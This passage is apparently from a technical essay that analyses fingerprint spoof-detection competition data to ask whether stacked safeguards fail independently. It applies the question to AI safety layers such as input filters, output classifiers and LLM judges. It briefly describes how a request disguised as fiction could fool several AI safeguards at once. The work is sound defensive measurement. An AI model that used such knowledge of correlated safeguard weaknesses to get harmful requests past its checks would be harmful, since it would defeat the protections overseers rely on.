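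In 2023, a complete system again accepted more spoofs than its detector passed. *LivDet2023* (Micheletto, Casula and colleagues, 2023) lists an entry called unina4, whose detector passed 28.2% of ScreenSpoof copies on the Green Bit scanner, while the complete system accepted 39.1%. On a Jenetric scanner that the entrants hadn't known about, the figures were 34.4% and 40.4%.

In both years, testing the detector alone would have missed the fault. The product rule would have missed it too, because it can only predict that a second layer helps. It is also worth testing the layers together in an AI stack that merges risk scores or lets a later stage clear what an earlier one flagged, as the cascade described earlier does.

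### When the matcher makes up for a weak detector

LivDet19_CNN, an anonymous entry from 2019, showed the opposite pattern to ZJUT_Det_S. On the Digital Persona scanner, which captures only part of the fingerprint, its detector passed 40.6% of spoofs. The complete system still rejected 98.3% of impostors and spoofs combined. Even if the remaining 1.7% were all spoofs, the system would have accepted only about 3.6% of spoof comparisons, assuming the same split between impostors and spoofs as before.

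A matcher can stop spoofs because copying a fingerprint loses detail. Micheletto and colleagues note that some materials leave bubbles or distort the edges of ridges, and a distorted copy may no longer resemble the template closely enough to match. A strict matcher will reject many such copies even though it doesn't test for liveness, but it will also reject genuine users whose finger was dry or badly placed. LivDet19_CNN rejected 33% of genuine attempts on that scanner.

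HallymMMC, from Hallym University, was more extreme. On Green Bit consensual copies in 2021, its detector passed 39.2% of spoofs, but the complete system accepted only 0.01%, or about one in 8,200. The complete system also rejected 53% of genuine attempts, so the low joint miss rate alone overstates how well it worked.

Some matchers blocked spoofs while rejecting fewer genuine attempts. The detector in one 2023 entry, unina1, passed every spoof on a scanner by Integrated Biometrics. The complete system accepted 13.7% of those spoofs and rejected only 3.9% of genuine attempts. Testing the detector alone would have suggested that the system had no defence against them. Since the detector stopped no spoofs, 13.7% is probably close to the matcher's own miss rate on them.

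How much a matcher helps depends on the material. In the 2021 results, detectors recognised copies made of Body Double, a silicone, fairly easily, but complete systems still accepted many of them. Micheletto and colleagues attribute this to how well the copies preserved the minutiae. Two glue-like materials did well against both detectors and matchers. The organisers think the detectors struggled with these because that year's training images included only silicone and rubber. For an attacker, these materials are equivalent to the hard attacks in the earlier model, except that the two layers failed for different reasons. The detectors apparently lacked training examples, while the matchers were fooled because the copies were good.

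### New kinds of copy, new scanners

The 2021 edition tested the same entries on consensual and ScreenSpoof copies, but the only copies in the training images were consensual. For each type of copy, the table shows the share of spoofs that the detector passed (APCER) and the share that the whole system accepted (IAPMR), all on the Green Bit scanner. The last column shows the share of genuine attempts that the system rejected in the consensual test.

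| Entry | Consensual: detector | Consensual: system | ScreenSpoof: detector | ScreenSpoof: system | Genuine rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLWLivDetW | 8.2% | 4.8% | 54.4% | 35.4% | 2.4% |
| LivDet21DanC1 | 25.4% | 11.1% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| LivDet21CanC1 | 30.0% | 12.9% | 25.0% | 15.5% | 0.8% |
| ALD_B | 28.4% | 1.4% | 82.3% | 20.4% | 8.5% |
| ALD_A | 23.3% | 31.1% | 81.0% | 37.2% | 68.5% |

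JLWLivDetW had the best result of these on consensual detection, but ScreenSpoof copies got past the complete system seven times as often as consensual copies did. For ALD_B, the rate rose from 1.4% to 20.4%. If a spoof had to pass both of ALD_B's layers, the matcher accepted about 5% of the consensual copies that had passed the detector and about 25% of the ScreenSpoof ones. The ScreenSpoof copies did better against both the detector and the matcher.

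The two LivDet21 entries came from Dermalog, which had trained them on extra data of its own. ScreenSpoof had little effect on them on this scanner but a large effect on Dermalog's own scanner. There, LivDet21CanC1's detector passed 0.2% of consensual copies and 59.1% of ScreenSpoof copies, and the complete system accepted 0.1% and 33.8%. Most developers don't measure the joint miss rate, and a rate measured on consensual copies would have been too low by a factor of several hundred.

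In 2023 entrants were also tested on unfamiliar scanners. For two of the four scanners, they received live fingerprints but no spoofs, and weren't told the make. Micheletto and colleagues report that detectors passed 14.9% of spoofs on average on the known scanners and 39.6% on the unknown ones. The unknown scanners were tested only with ScreenSpoof copies and the known ones with both types, but this doesn't explain the gap, because the average for ScreenSpoof copies alone on the known scanners was also about 15%. Complete systems accepted about 5% of ScreenSpoof copies on the known scanners and about 15% on the unknown ones. The second layer therefore lowered the miss rate in both settings, but didn't stop it from rising when the scanner was unfamiliar.

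Individual results differed widely from the averages. CIS_W, from Peking University, accepted no spoofs on the Jenetric scanner and 0.5% on the Integrated Biometrics scanner. ScreenSpoof was also no longer always the harder type. In 2023, complete systems accepted more consensual copies than ScreenSpoof copies on the Green Bit scanner. The organisers left the reason for later research.

*LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025) describes the ninth and latest edition, which supplied no training images, so entrants had to find their own. Only three systems took part in the joint test on ordinary contact scanners. The most balanced came from the company JIIOV Technology. Its detector passed 27.3% of spoofs overall, and the complete system accepted 16.5%. The complete system accepted 4% to 5% of consensual copies, depending on the scanner, but 26% to 30% of ScreenSpoof copies. ScreenSpoof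 had entered the competition four years earlier, and JIIOV's training data included the 2021 and 2023 sets.

### Does a better detector mean a better system?

Casula and colleagues wrote that, in the 2021 results, higher accuracy for the complete system always went with higher accuracy for the detector, whatever the dataset. They inferred that the detector largely determines how well the system performs. The 2022 review repeats the claim. If it held, developers could keep testing detectors alone, at least when choosing between them.

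Their own results contradict this claim. Of the two Naples entries in the table, ALD_A had the more accurate detector on Green Bit consensual copies (91.9% against 90.2% for ALD_B), but as a complete system it was only 56.3% accurate, against 96.6% for ALD_B. The ten entries on that dataset make 45 pairs, and in 13 of them the system with the better detector did worse overall. Even if ALD_A is excluded as possibly broken, the same is true of six of the remaining 36 pairs.

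Some reversals are large even between working systems. On Green Bit ScreenSpoof copies, JLWLivDetW's detector was 80.6% accurate and ALD_B's 72.2%, but ALD_B was the better complete system, at 90.3% against 86.9%. (The Dermalog ScreenSpoof results are less use for this check, because the error rates printed for two entries contradict their accuracy figures.)

The claim is more accurate as a statement about averages. As a group, the entries' detectors and complete systems were both more accurate on Dermalog's consensual copies than on Green Bit's. A very poor detector also often makes the complete system less accurate. In 2019, the detector from an entry called halekim accepted 62% of Green Bit spoofs, and the entry's complete system was the second worst on that scanner, after ZJUT_Det_S. A good detector helps, but the ranking of detectors doesn't reliably predict the ranking of the systems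 built around them.

### Why genuine users got locked out

CIS_W and a close variant had the most accurate complete systems of 2023. On Green Bit consensual copies, CIS_W's detector passed 7.2% of spoofs, and the complete system accepted 5.5% but also rejected 15.2% of genuine attempts. Micheletto and colleagues noted that every entry rejected genuine attempts far more often than ordinary matchers do, and took this as confirmation that adding a spoof detector substantially affects recognition.

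That explanation doesn't fit CIS_W on this scanner. Its detector wrongly rejected 0.05% of live fingers. A third of the live comparisons were genuine attempts, and the rest were impostor attempts. Even if all those errors had fallen on genuine attempts, the detector could have rejected only 0.15% of them. The other rejections, 15% of genuine attempts, must have come from the matcher, its threshold or the fusion rule.

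The matcher is the most likely cause. Peking University submitted six entries whose detectors passed between 7.2% and 19.3% of these spoofs, yet all six entries rejected between 15.2% and 15.3% of genuine attempts. Two entries from the Brazilian university UNESP rejected only about 1% of genuine attempts on the same scanner, but only because their matchers accepted almost everyone, including about 98% of impostors.

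On the Integrated Biometrics scanner, by contrast, the organisers' explanation fits the results well. CIS_W's detector rejected 20.3% of live fingers, and the complete system rejected 19.4% of genuine attempts. The detector had no example spoofs from that scanner, and it seems to have achieved its very low miss rate by readily classifying fingers as spoofs, including live ones.

The organisers' general point has better support in *Fingerprint recognition with embedded software-based presentation attacks detection* (Micheletto, Marcialis and colleagues, 2021), which compares the best three complete systems of 2019 with a leading commercial matcher. The three systems had an average equal error rate of 4.85%, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. The matcher's maker reported a rate of at most 0.88% for the matcher without spoofs.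 The two figures come from different tests, so they give only a rough idea of the size of the gap.

They also simulated how the detector's threshold affects the combined system, using a model that assumes the two layers' errors are independent. They paired the most accurate detector of 2019, at two settings, with each of two matchers. The strict setting let through 1% of spoofs, and the lenient one wrongly rejected 1% of live fingers. The strict setting was worthwhile only if more than half of all illegitimate attempts used spoofs. Otherwise, the harm from rejecting genuine users outweighed the benefit. This drawback was especially large on the Digital Persona scanner, where letting through so few spoofs meant rejecting many live fingers. Replacing the medium-quality matcher with the top one changed the combined system's performance little, so in this simulation the detector did largely determine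 the result.

In their model, the share of genuine users accepted is the matcher's share multiplied by one minus the detector's wrongful rejection rate. CIS_W wrongly rejects 0.05% of genuine users, so the model predicts that adding it would lock out only 0.05% of those the matcher accepts. If anything, the paper that the 2023 report cites for its explanation is therefore evidence against that explanation in this case.

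The 2025 edition produced the most extreme example. UNIFESP, an entry from the Federal University of São Paulo, accepted just 0.22% of spoofs, by far the lowest rate of the three contact systems, but it also rejected 99.7% of genuine attempts. Its detector had wrongly rejected only 7.5% of live fingers, so here too most of the rejections had another cause. Orrù and colleagues suspect that the detector and the matcher were mismatched in their features or calibration. Derm_CL, the one system that worked from phone photographs, rejected nearly as many genuine attempts, 97.7%, but in its case the cause was the detector, which classed 95.3% of live fingers as spoofs.

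Both failures are hard to see in the overall accuracy, which was 79.9% for UNIFESP and 80.3% for Derm_CL. The test included two impostors and two spoofs for every genuine attempt, so a system that rejected everybody would have scored 80%.

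## Were the fingerprint layers independent, and would the reason hold for AI?

LivDet's results omit the matchers' miss rates, so they can't show directly whether most entries' layers failed independently. Micheletto and colleagues assumed independence in their 2021 simulation, described earlier, and checked its predictions against real combinations of detector and matcher.

### A formula for two layers in sequence

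The model describes a system that accepts an attempt only if both layers accept it. For a spoof, the chance of getting in is

$$P(\text{match and pass} \mid \text{spoof}) = P(\text{match} \mid \text{spoof}) \times P(\text{pass} \mid \text{spoof, match})$$

where "match" means that the matcher accepts the image and "pass" means that the detector does. This is the earlier exact formula, $J = m_1 \times m_{2|1}$, with the matcher as the first layer.

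Two hypotheses simplify it. The first is that whether the person is authorised makes no difference to the detector, once we know whether the finger is live and whether it matched. The second, which matters more here, is that once we know whether the finger is live or fake, a match doesn't change the chance that the detector accepts it. For spoofs, this gives the product rule:

$$\text{IAPMR}_{\text{system}} = \text{IAPMR}_{\text{matcher}} \times \text{APCER}_{\text{detector}}$$

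For genuine users, the share accepted (GAR, or 100% minus FNMR) is

$$\text{GAR}_{\text{system}} = \text{GAR}_{\text{matcher}} \times (1 - \text{BPCER}_{\text{detector}})$$

The share of impostors accepted shrinks by the same factor, because impostors also present live fingers.

Suppose a matcher accepts 98% of genuine users and 60% of spoofs, and a detector passes 10% of spoofs and wrongly rejects 2% of live fingers. The combined system should accept 6% of spoofs and 96% of genuine users.

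The model allows the two decisions to be related across all attempts, as they may well be, since genuine users usually pass both layers. It assumes the decisions are unrelated only once we know whether the finger is live or fake, that is, among the spoofs or among the live fingers.

Micheletto and colleagues derive the formulas separately for running the matcher first and running the detector first, and get the same result. The results must match because a system that needs both layers to accept lets in the same attempts in either order.

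Making thousands of fake fingers is slow and expensive, but vendors already have error curves for their own detectors and matchers. With the model, a designer could combine two such curves to estimate how the whole system would perform before building it. In the doctoral thesis *Fusion of fingerprint presentation attacks detection and matching*, Micheletto (2023) calls the simulator Bio-WISE and gives a public web address for it.

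### How well the formula predicted real combinations

To test the model, Micheletto and colleagues paired each detector that competitors had submitted in 2017 and 2019 with Bozorth3, a free matcher from the US standards institute NIST. They used the formulas to predict the combined error curves, then ran the images through both layers and measured the actual curves. The thesis puts the number of detectors at over eighty, which probably counts each of the 29 entries once for each of three scanners.

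They used the same two detector settings as in the simulation: strict (1% of spoofs passed) and lenient (1% of live fingers rejected). The table gives the average gap between prediction and measurement, in percentage points:

| Share accepted | Strict, 2017 | Strict, 2019 | Lenient, 2017 | Lenient, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofs | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Genuine users | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
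| Impostors | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At the strict setting, the errors for spoofs had to be small because the detector passes only 1% of spoofs, so the joint rate must lie between 0% and 1% however the failures overlap. If the matcher accepts 5% of spoofs at some threshold, the formula predicts a joint rate of 0.05%. If the true rate were 0.10%, the formula would be wrong by a factor of two, but the gap would be only 0.05 percentage points, the same as the 2019 average error.

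The lenient setting is a harder test because it leaves much more room for error. The two best detectors of 2019 passed between 0.3% and 56% of spoofs in this setting, depending on the scanner. If a detector passes 41% of spoofs and a matcher accepts half of them, the formula gives 20.5%, while the true joint rate could be anything from 0% to 41%. An error of a fifth of a point there would be strong evidence for independence. The published averages are weaker evidence because they also include combinations that let in few spoofs, where a large error was impossible. Micheletto and colleagues don't give the errors relative to the rates they were predicting. In 2019 the standard deviation of the errors for spoofs (0.13 points) was larger than the average error, so the formula must have fitted a few combinations much worse than the rest.

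The largest error overall, about 1.9 points, was for genuine users, not spoofs, and came from a 2017 detector at the strict setting. The published gaps don't show direction, so this could mean more lockouts than predicted or fewer. Fewer seems more likely to me, because a dry or badly placed finger could fail both layers at once.

The researchers had assembled all these systems themselves, with a rule that both layers must accept. They also tried the model on complete systems from 2019 whose builders had combined the layers in other ways. As they expected, the errors were too large for the model to be usable, though they give no figures. The formula can't explain systems like ALD_A, which accepted more spoofs than its own detector passed, because multiplying the detector's miss rate by the matcher's can only lower it.

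### What the assumption rests on

Micheletto and colleagues give two reasons for assuming independence. One is that a detector is supposed to determine whether a finger is live regardless of whose finger it is. Designers do aim for this, but both layers use the same image, so a feature of the image could affect both.

The other reason is empirical. They concede that spoof images are often of poorer quality than live ones and that independence may seem counter-intuitive. They then cite *A look at non-cooperative presentation attacks in fingerprint systems* (Marasco, Cando and colleagues, 2019) and reproduce plots of liveness scores against match scores for gelatine spoofs from the 2013 competition. The plots show no clear correlation. According to them, the study also contains a statistical analysis and results for other materials.

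This is fairly thin support for a general rule. Marasco and colleagues set out to find how well spoofs made from latent prints (marks left on a surface) succeed and how far existing detectors fail on them, not whether the layers were independent. Two scores can also be uncorrelated overall but related near the decision thresholds. And a plot for a single material can't show what happens when attackers use several.

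Some evidence also points the other way. In *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) Competition Series: 2009 to 2015*, Ghiani, Yambay and colleagues (2017) graded images with a standard NIST quality program. One detector from 2011 generally missed a smaller share of spoofs as they added lower-quality ones to the test, so the best copies were the hardest to detect. This pattern was less consistent once they included the worst images. Poor image quality also makes matchers less accurate, so a sharp copy is more likely to pass both layers and a blurred one is more likely to fail both.

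Improving the detector might also weaken the case for independence. The 2022 review by Micheletto and colleagues describes a "user-specific effect", in which detectors are substantially more accurate when their training data include other images of the same person's finger. A fingerprint system already stores an image or template of each user, so it could give the detector this advantage. The review calls such information essential for a detector in a complete system. But a detector that uses it judges liveness partly by whose finger it is, which removes the first reason for expecting independence.

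Other researchers have modelled the relationship between the layers instead of assuming they are independent. An early example, *Combining match scores with liveness values in a fingerprint verification system* (Marasco, Ding and Ross, 2012), uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows mark direct influences and each variable has a table of probabilities. Later work by Rattani, Poh and Ross added the scanner as an influence on image quality, liveness score and match score. A network like this can represent a common cause, such as a scanner that makes spoofs more likely to pass both layers.

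According to Micheletto, the 2012 method beat the matcher alone when there were spoof attacks. That doesn't prove the layers depend on each other, because combining two independent scores also helps. He objects that a designer can't use these methods to predict a system's error rates without building and testing it. The simple formula does allow such predictions, which is an advantage but has no bearing on whether the formula is right.

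### A check with the 2023 results

Comparing several entries from one team can test for independence without published matcher rates. Suppose the entries share a matcher and differ only in their detectors. If the layers are independent, the matcher should accept the same share of spoofs whichever detector let them through. That share is the system's miss rate divided by the detector's miss rate.

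Micheletto and colleagues' 2023 results include six systems from Peking University. On consensual copies from the Green Bit scanner, their detectors passed between 7.2% and 19.3% of spoofs, and the systems accepted between 76% and 78% of the spoofs that got past the detector. The acceptance rate barely changed from system to system, as we would expect if the layers were independent. There is no sign that the better detectors passed only the best copies, which would also match more easily.

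The results differ on the Jenetric scanner, where all the spoofs were ScreenSpoof copies. The table leaves out a sixth entry, CIS_W, whose detector passed no spoofs.

| Entry | Live fingers the detector rejected | Genuine users the system accepted | Implied GAR of the matcher | Spoofs the detector passed | Share of those the system accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_knn | 1.6% | 81.1% | 82.4% | 16.7% | 62% |
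| CIS_F_v2 | 2.4% | 80.1% | 82.0% | 32.5% | 57% |
| S_cls | 3.3% | 79.5% | 82.2% | 13.8% | 46% |
| CIS_Wens | 3.4% | 79.2% | 82.0% | 1.6% | 48% |
| CIS_F | 4.8% | 78.2% | 82.1% | 16.7% | 42% |

The fourth column is the system's acceptance rate divided by the share of live fingers that the detector accepted, which follows from the formula for genuine users. It hardly varies between entries, and is 82.1% even for CIS_W, whose detector rejected 10.4% of live fingers. So the entries almost certainly shared a matcher, and the two layers' false alarms were close to independent.

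If the layers also missed spoofs independently, the last column should be just as steady, but it ranges from 42% to 62%. The clearest comparison is between S_knn and CIS_F. Both detectors passed 16.7% of spoofs, but the complete system with one detector accepted 10.4% of spoofs and the system with the other accepted 7.1%. Each detector passed about 500 of the 3,000 images, which is too many for chance to explain that difference. A test of the detectors alone would have rated them equal against spoofs.

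The table can't show whether the product rule would be too high or too low, because that depends on the matcher's own miss rate. The results from the University of Naples on the Integrated Biometrics scanner do supply that rate: 13.7%, from unina1, whose detector passed every spoof. Two other Naples entries had detectors that stopped some spoofs:

| Entry | Spoofs the detector passed | Product rule | Spoofs the system accepted |
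|---|---|---|---|
| unina1 | 100% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| unina5 | 91.0% | 12.4% | 13.7% |
| unina6 | 46.1% | 6.3% | 9.8% |

The detector in unina6 stopped more than half the spoofs, but the number that got in fell by only 28%. Apparently, the matcher would have rejected many of the spoofs the detector stopped. The three systems accepted slightly different shares of impostors (between 3.25% and 3.41%), so their matching may not have been identical, but a difference that small is unlikely to explain the gap for unina6.

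The formula is therefore a reasonable first estimate for fingerprint systems, and a better one for genuine users than for spoofs. It was too low by a factor of about 1.6 for one system, while consensual copies on another scanner showed no sign of dependence. The overlap was far greater between Knight and Leveson's programs, where the average pair failed together about 36 times as often as independence predicted.

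### How a mixture of attacks creates dependence

Layers can be independent for each type of attack but not when the types are mixed. Casula and colleagues' 2021 results for ALD_B on the Green Bit scanner give an example. Its detector passed 28.4% of consensual copies, and the complete system accepted 1.4%. For ScreenSpoof copies, the rates were 82.3% and 20.4%.

The calculation below is only an illustration. It assumes that a spoof had to pass both of ALD_B's layers and that, within each type of copy, the layers failed independently. As before, this puts the matcher's own miss rates at about 5% and 25%. Now suppose that an attacker uses both types and the developer, unaware of the difference, measures each layer's average miss rate and multiplies:

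| ScreenSpoof share of attacks | Product rule | True joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 8.3% | 10.9% |
| 90% | 17.6% | 18.5% |
| 100% | 20.4% | 20.4% |

The product rule is exact when all or none of the spoofs are ScreenSpoof copies, and too low for any mix, even though the layers are assumed to stay the same. ScreenSpoof copies are harder for both layers to stop, so a spoof that gets past the detector is more likely than the average spoof to be a ScreenSpoof copy, and therefore more likely to match.

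The gap follows from the covariance formula. For an equal mixture of two types, the covariance is half the difference between the detector's two miss rates, multiplied by half the difference between the matcher's two miss rates. Here that is 0.270 × 0.099, or 2.7 percentage points.

Mixing types of copy can also make the product rule's estimate too high. The detector in Dermalog's entry LivDet21DanC1 passed 3.3% of ScreenSpoof copies and 25.4% of consensual ones. The complete system accepted 1.9% and 11.1%, respectively. On the same assumptions, its matcher accepted 58% of ScreenSpoof copies and 44% of consensual ones, so it was weaker against the type that the detector caught more often. For an equal mixture, the product rule gives 7.3%, while the true joint rate is 6.5%.

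So the same two types of attack produce positive dependence in one system and negative dependence in another. The mix of spoof materials in a test set can also change the covariance. Glue-like spoofs fooled both layers in 2021, so a test set with many of them would raise it. Body Double spoofs fooled mainly the matchers, so a test set with many of those could lower it.

This also limits the 2021 validation. The 2017 and 2019 test sets contained only consensual copies, in three materials for each scanner. Layers that looked independent on those images could have looked dependent if the test had included a new way of making copies, as the next competition did.

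### Several detectors looking at one image

A spoof detector and a matcher look for different things, but several spoof detectors examining the same image all look for signs that the finger is fake. This makes a group of spoof detectors a closer parallel to a stack of AI classifiers that all look for harmful content.

Ghiani and colleagues combined three of the four best detectors from the 2015 competition. They couldn't use the fourth because it gave only scores of 0 or 100. They first plotted the detectors' scores for each image against one another. Many images that received an uncertain score from one detector did not receive one from the others, so the researchers concluded that the detectors might complement each other.

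They then tried three ways of combining the detectors: adding the scores, multiplying the scores, and taking a majority vote. Combining generally worked better than using a single detector, and adding the scores worked best. They explain that when two detectors give slightly wrong scores, a third with a strongly correct score can outweigh them. But on the Digital Persona scanner, combining the detectors made performance worse. At a setting that rejected 1% of live fingers, the three detectors had passed 19%, 51% and 81% of spoofs on that scanner, so the best detector was being combined with two much weaker ones.

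For comparison, they also plotted an imaginary "Oracle" that gets an image right whenever at least one of the three detectors does. The Oracle misses a spoof only if all three detectors do, so its miss rate is the joint miss rate of a stack in which any layer can block. But it accepts a live finger if any detector accepts it, while a real stack would need all three to accept. Nobody can build the Oracle, because it would have to know in advance whether the finger was live. It shows how much the detectors' abilities differ, but not how well a real stack would work.

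Better results from combining detectors don't show that they fail independently. They only show that the detectors don't always fail together. The same data contain a clear sign of shared difficulty. The test included some materials that were absent from the training images, and every one of the three detectors missed more of these than of the familiar materials on every one of the four scanners. On the Crossmatch scanner, with each detector set to reject 1% of live fingers, the miss rates were:

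| Detector | Familiar materials | Unfamiliar materials | All spoofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| nogueira | 1.9% | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| unina | 2.5% | 14.5% | 7.4% |
| anonym | 10.8% | 29.8% | 18.6% |

Multiplying the detectors' overall miss rates predicts that 0.037% of spoofs would get past all three. If the detectors instead failed independently within each group, all three would miss 0.005% of the familiar spoofs and 0.16% of the unfamiliar ones. The average over the whole test would be 0.069%, almost twice the first estimate. This figure is also an illustration, because Ghiani and colleagues don't publish the number of spoofs that all three missed. It includes only the dependence that comes from unfamiliar materials. If some copies in each group were also better than others, the real figure would probably be higher.

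In 2021 Casula and colleagues published pictures of spoofs, in several materials, that every detector had classified as live. They attribute this to the quality of the copies, which reproduced even the pores of the skin. The pictures alone don't prove shared failure, because detectors that miss many spoofs will sometimes all miss the same one by chance. On ScreenSpoof copies from the Dermalog scanner, many miss rates were above 50%, and multiplying the rates for the joint test's detectors gives an expected number of at least seven spoofs, out of the 2,460 in the test, that would fool them all by chance. On consensual copies from the Green Bit scanner, the expected number is about 0.015, so even one would be strong evidence of dependence. One can't tell which explanation applies without knowing how many spoofs fooled every detector, and on which scanner.

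### How far the comparison with AI goes

The best argument that the layers in fingerprint systems are independent is that they do different jobs and use different evidence in the image. A forger needs a copy that passes both layers, and copying the ridges accurately doesn't remove the traces that silicone or glue leaves in the image. Even so, the 2023 results show that the layers were noticeably dependent in some systems.

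Most layers around a language model have the same job, which is to decide whether something is harmful. The argument from different jobs therefore doesn't apply to them:

| | Detector and matcher | Several spoof detectors | Typical AI stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the layers decide | Whether the finger is live; whose it is | Whether the finger is live | Mostly whether content or an action is harmful |
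| What they work from | One image, plus a stored template for the matcher | One image | Overlapping parts of a conversation, and sometimes activations |
| What a successful attack needs | A copy that looks live and matches one person | A copy that looks live | A request that seems harmless but still gets the harmful result |

An attacker who disguises a request as part of a novel may mislead an input filter and an LLM judge for the same reason. By contrast, a forger who improves the ridges on a fake finger gets it past the matcher but not necessarily past the detector.

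AI layers can still differ in the information they use. An output classifier may recognise dangerous instructions in an answer even if the prompt looked innocent, and a gate on an agent's actions may catch a harmful command whatever reasoning led to it. These differences are a better reason to hope for less overlap in failures than the number of layers or their having been built by separate teams. Someone attacking an AI system also faces a constraint much like the forger's. The disguise has to hide the harm from the safeguards but leave the request clear enough for the model to carry out, so some disguises will fail because they confuse the model too.

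The comparison may also not hold for false alarms. The Peking University systems rejected genuine users almost exactly as independence predicts, so their false alarms mostly added together. AI safeguards that look for the same thing may raise more of their false alarms on the same requests. A security researcher's legitimate question about malware, for example, could set off an input filter, an output classifier and a judge. This overlap would reduce the number of harmless requests the stack blocks, but it might come from the same similarity that makes the layers miss the same attacks.

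The AI safeguard most like a matcher is an access check, which decides whether a user may read a record or run a command. A persuasive prompt doesn't change the user's permissions, so there is little reason to expect an access check to fail on the same attacks as a classifier. But an access check can't determine whether an authorised chemist's question is dangerous, so the developer has to rely on layers that all judge harm to make that decision.

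## How should joint failure be measured?

To find out whether two layers miss the same attacks, a tester has to run both on every attack and record both verdicts. Many deployed stacks skip the second layer once the first has blocked something. A tester can use records from such a stack to calculate the joint miss rate but not the second layer's own miss rate, and so can't tell how much the misses overlap.

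Johnson and Schuckers give an example of better records from fingerprint security in *Evaluation of Presentation Attack Detection*. Their data set, available on request, includes both a match score and a liveness score for each comparison, with about 132,000 spoof comparisons in the test half. Anyone with the data can choose a threshold for each score and count how many spoofs pass the detector, the matcher, or both.

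### Four counts and what to compute from them

Each attack falls into one of four cells, depending on which layers miss it. The table shows the expected counts for 10,000 attacks in the earlier example, where 90% of attacks are easy (each layer misses them with probability 0.02) and 10% are hard (each layer misses them with probability 0.6).

| | Layer B misses | Layer B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
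| Layer A misses | 364 | 416 | 780 |
| Layer A catches | 416 | 8,804 | 9,220 |
| Total | 780 | 9,220 | 10,000 |

The conditional miss rate $m_{2|1}$ is 364 out of 780, or 47%. A developer deciding whether to put B behind A needs this number.

If the layers failed independently, both would miss about 61 of the 10,000 attacks (7.8% × 7.8%). The ratio of observed to predicted joint misses is therefore 6. This ratio is easy to understand but hard to compare between pairs of layers, because it can't exceed one divided by the larger miss rate. Two layers that each miss half of all attacks have a ratio of at most 2, even if they always fail together, while two that each miss 1% could reach 100.

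The correlation phi (φ) is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed with each miss coded as 1 and each catch as 0:

$$\varphi = \frac{J - m_1 m_2}{\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}}$$

It is 0 if the layers fail independently and negative if they tend to miss different attacks. In the example it is 0.42. Two layers with equal miss rates reach 1 if they miss exactly the same attacks, but layers with unequal rates can't get that far. Yang gives the ceiling for $m_1 \le m_2$:

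$$\varphi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{m_1(1-m_2)}{m_2(1-m_1)}}$$

Suppose A misses 5% of attacks, B misses 50%, and B misses everything that A misses. B then adds no protection, but phi is only 0.23 and the ratio is only 2. Dividing phi by its ceiling gives 1, which shows that the overlap is as large as it can be. The conditional miss rate also shows this if the tester starts with A's misses (100%), but not if the tester starts with B's (10%).

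Very reliable layers cause the opposite confusion. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, program versions failed about 700 times per million inputs on average, and pairs of versions failed together about 13 times. Two versions with exactly those rates would fail together about 27 times as often as the product rule predicts, yet their phi would be only 0.02. Both figures are correct, because the 13 joint failures are only about 2% of each version's failures, but the product rule predicts about 0.5.

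### The beta factor

Engineers who design physical safety systems usually describe joint failure with the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides, define it by splitting a component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a part due to causes that it shares with the other components:

$$\lambda = \lambda_{\text{ind}} + \lambda_{\text{common}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda_{\text{common}}}{\lambda}$$

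Beta is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. The conditional miss rate is slightly higher because it also includes cases where two components fail together by coincidence. Treating each miss in the 90/10 example as either common or independent gives a beta of about 0.44, and coincidence accounts for the rest of the 47% conditional miss rate.

Engineers often estimate beta with a checklist instead of measuring it. The one in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, has 37 questions about topics such as physical separation, diversity and staff training. The answers give a beta between 1% and 10% for sensors. Rausand and Lundteigen note criticisms that many questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem arbitrary. If an AI developer used even the top value, 10%, for the two layers in the example, they would estimate a joint miss rate of 1.3%,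 when the true rate is 3.6%.

The standard model also assumes that a common cause disables every component at once. With a beta of 0.44, it predicts that adding a third layer would lower the joint miss rate only from 3.6% to 3.4%. The true rate for three layers is 2.2%, because a hard attack makes each layer likely, but not certain, to miss. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) avoids this assumption by using a pairwise version, which measures the share of one component's failure rate due to events that also disable a particular second component.

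### How many layers is a stack worth?

Yang proposed a measure in 2026 that expresses overlap as a number of layers. For a stack with joint miss rate $J$, it asks how many independent layers would give the same result if each had the stack's average miss rate:

$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln J}{\ln g}$$

Here $g$ is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two layers is $\sqrt{m_1 m_2}$. If the layers fail independently, $n_{\text{mult}}$ equals the number of layers. In the 90/10 example, $n_{\text{mult}}$ is ln(0.0364) / ln(0.078), so the two layers are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. Three such layers are equivalent to 1.5, and five to 1.9.

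In the next table, each layer again has ten hard attacks out of 100 and misses 7.8% of all attacks on its own. The rows differ only in how many hard attacks the layers share.

| Hard attacks in common | Joint miss rate | Conditional miss rate | Observed / predicted | φ | $n_{\text{mult}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6% | 47% | 6.0 | 0.42 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.0% | 25% | 3.2 | 0.19 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.61% | 7.8% | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
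| 0 | 0.27% | 3.5% | 0.4 | −0.05 | 2.3 |

When miss rates differ, $n_{\text{mult}}$ is above 1 even for layers that overlap completely. Its floor is

$$\frac{\ln(\min_i m_i)}{\ln g}$$

When the layers miss 5% and 50% and B adds nothing, $n_{\text{mult}}$ equals its floor of 1.62. A reader who saw only "1.62 layers" would think B was useful, so Yang reports the floor alongside each value. Yang also sometimes rescales the result so that 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence. On that scale, this pair scores 0 and the 90/10 pair scores 0.3.

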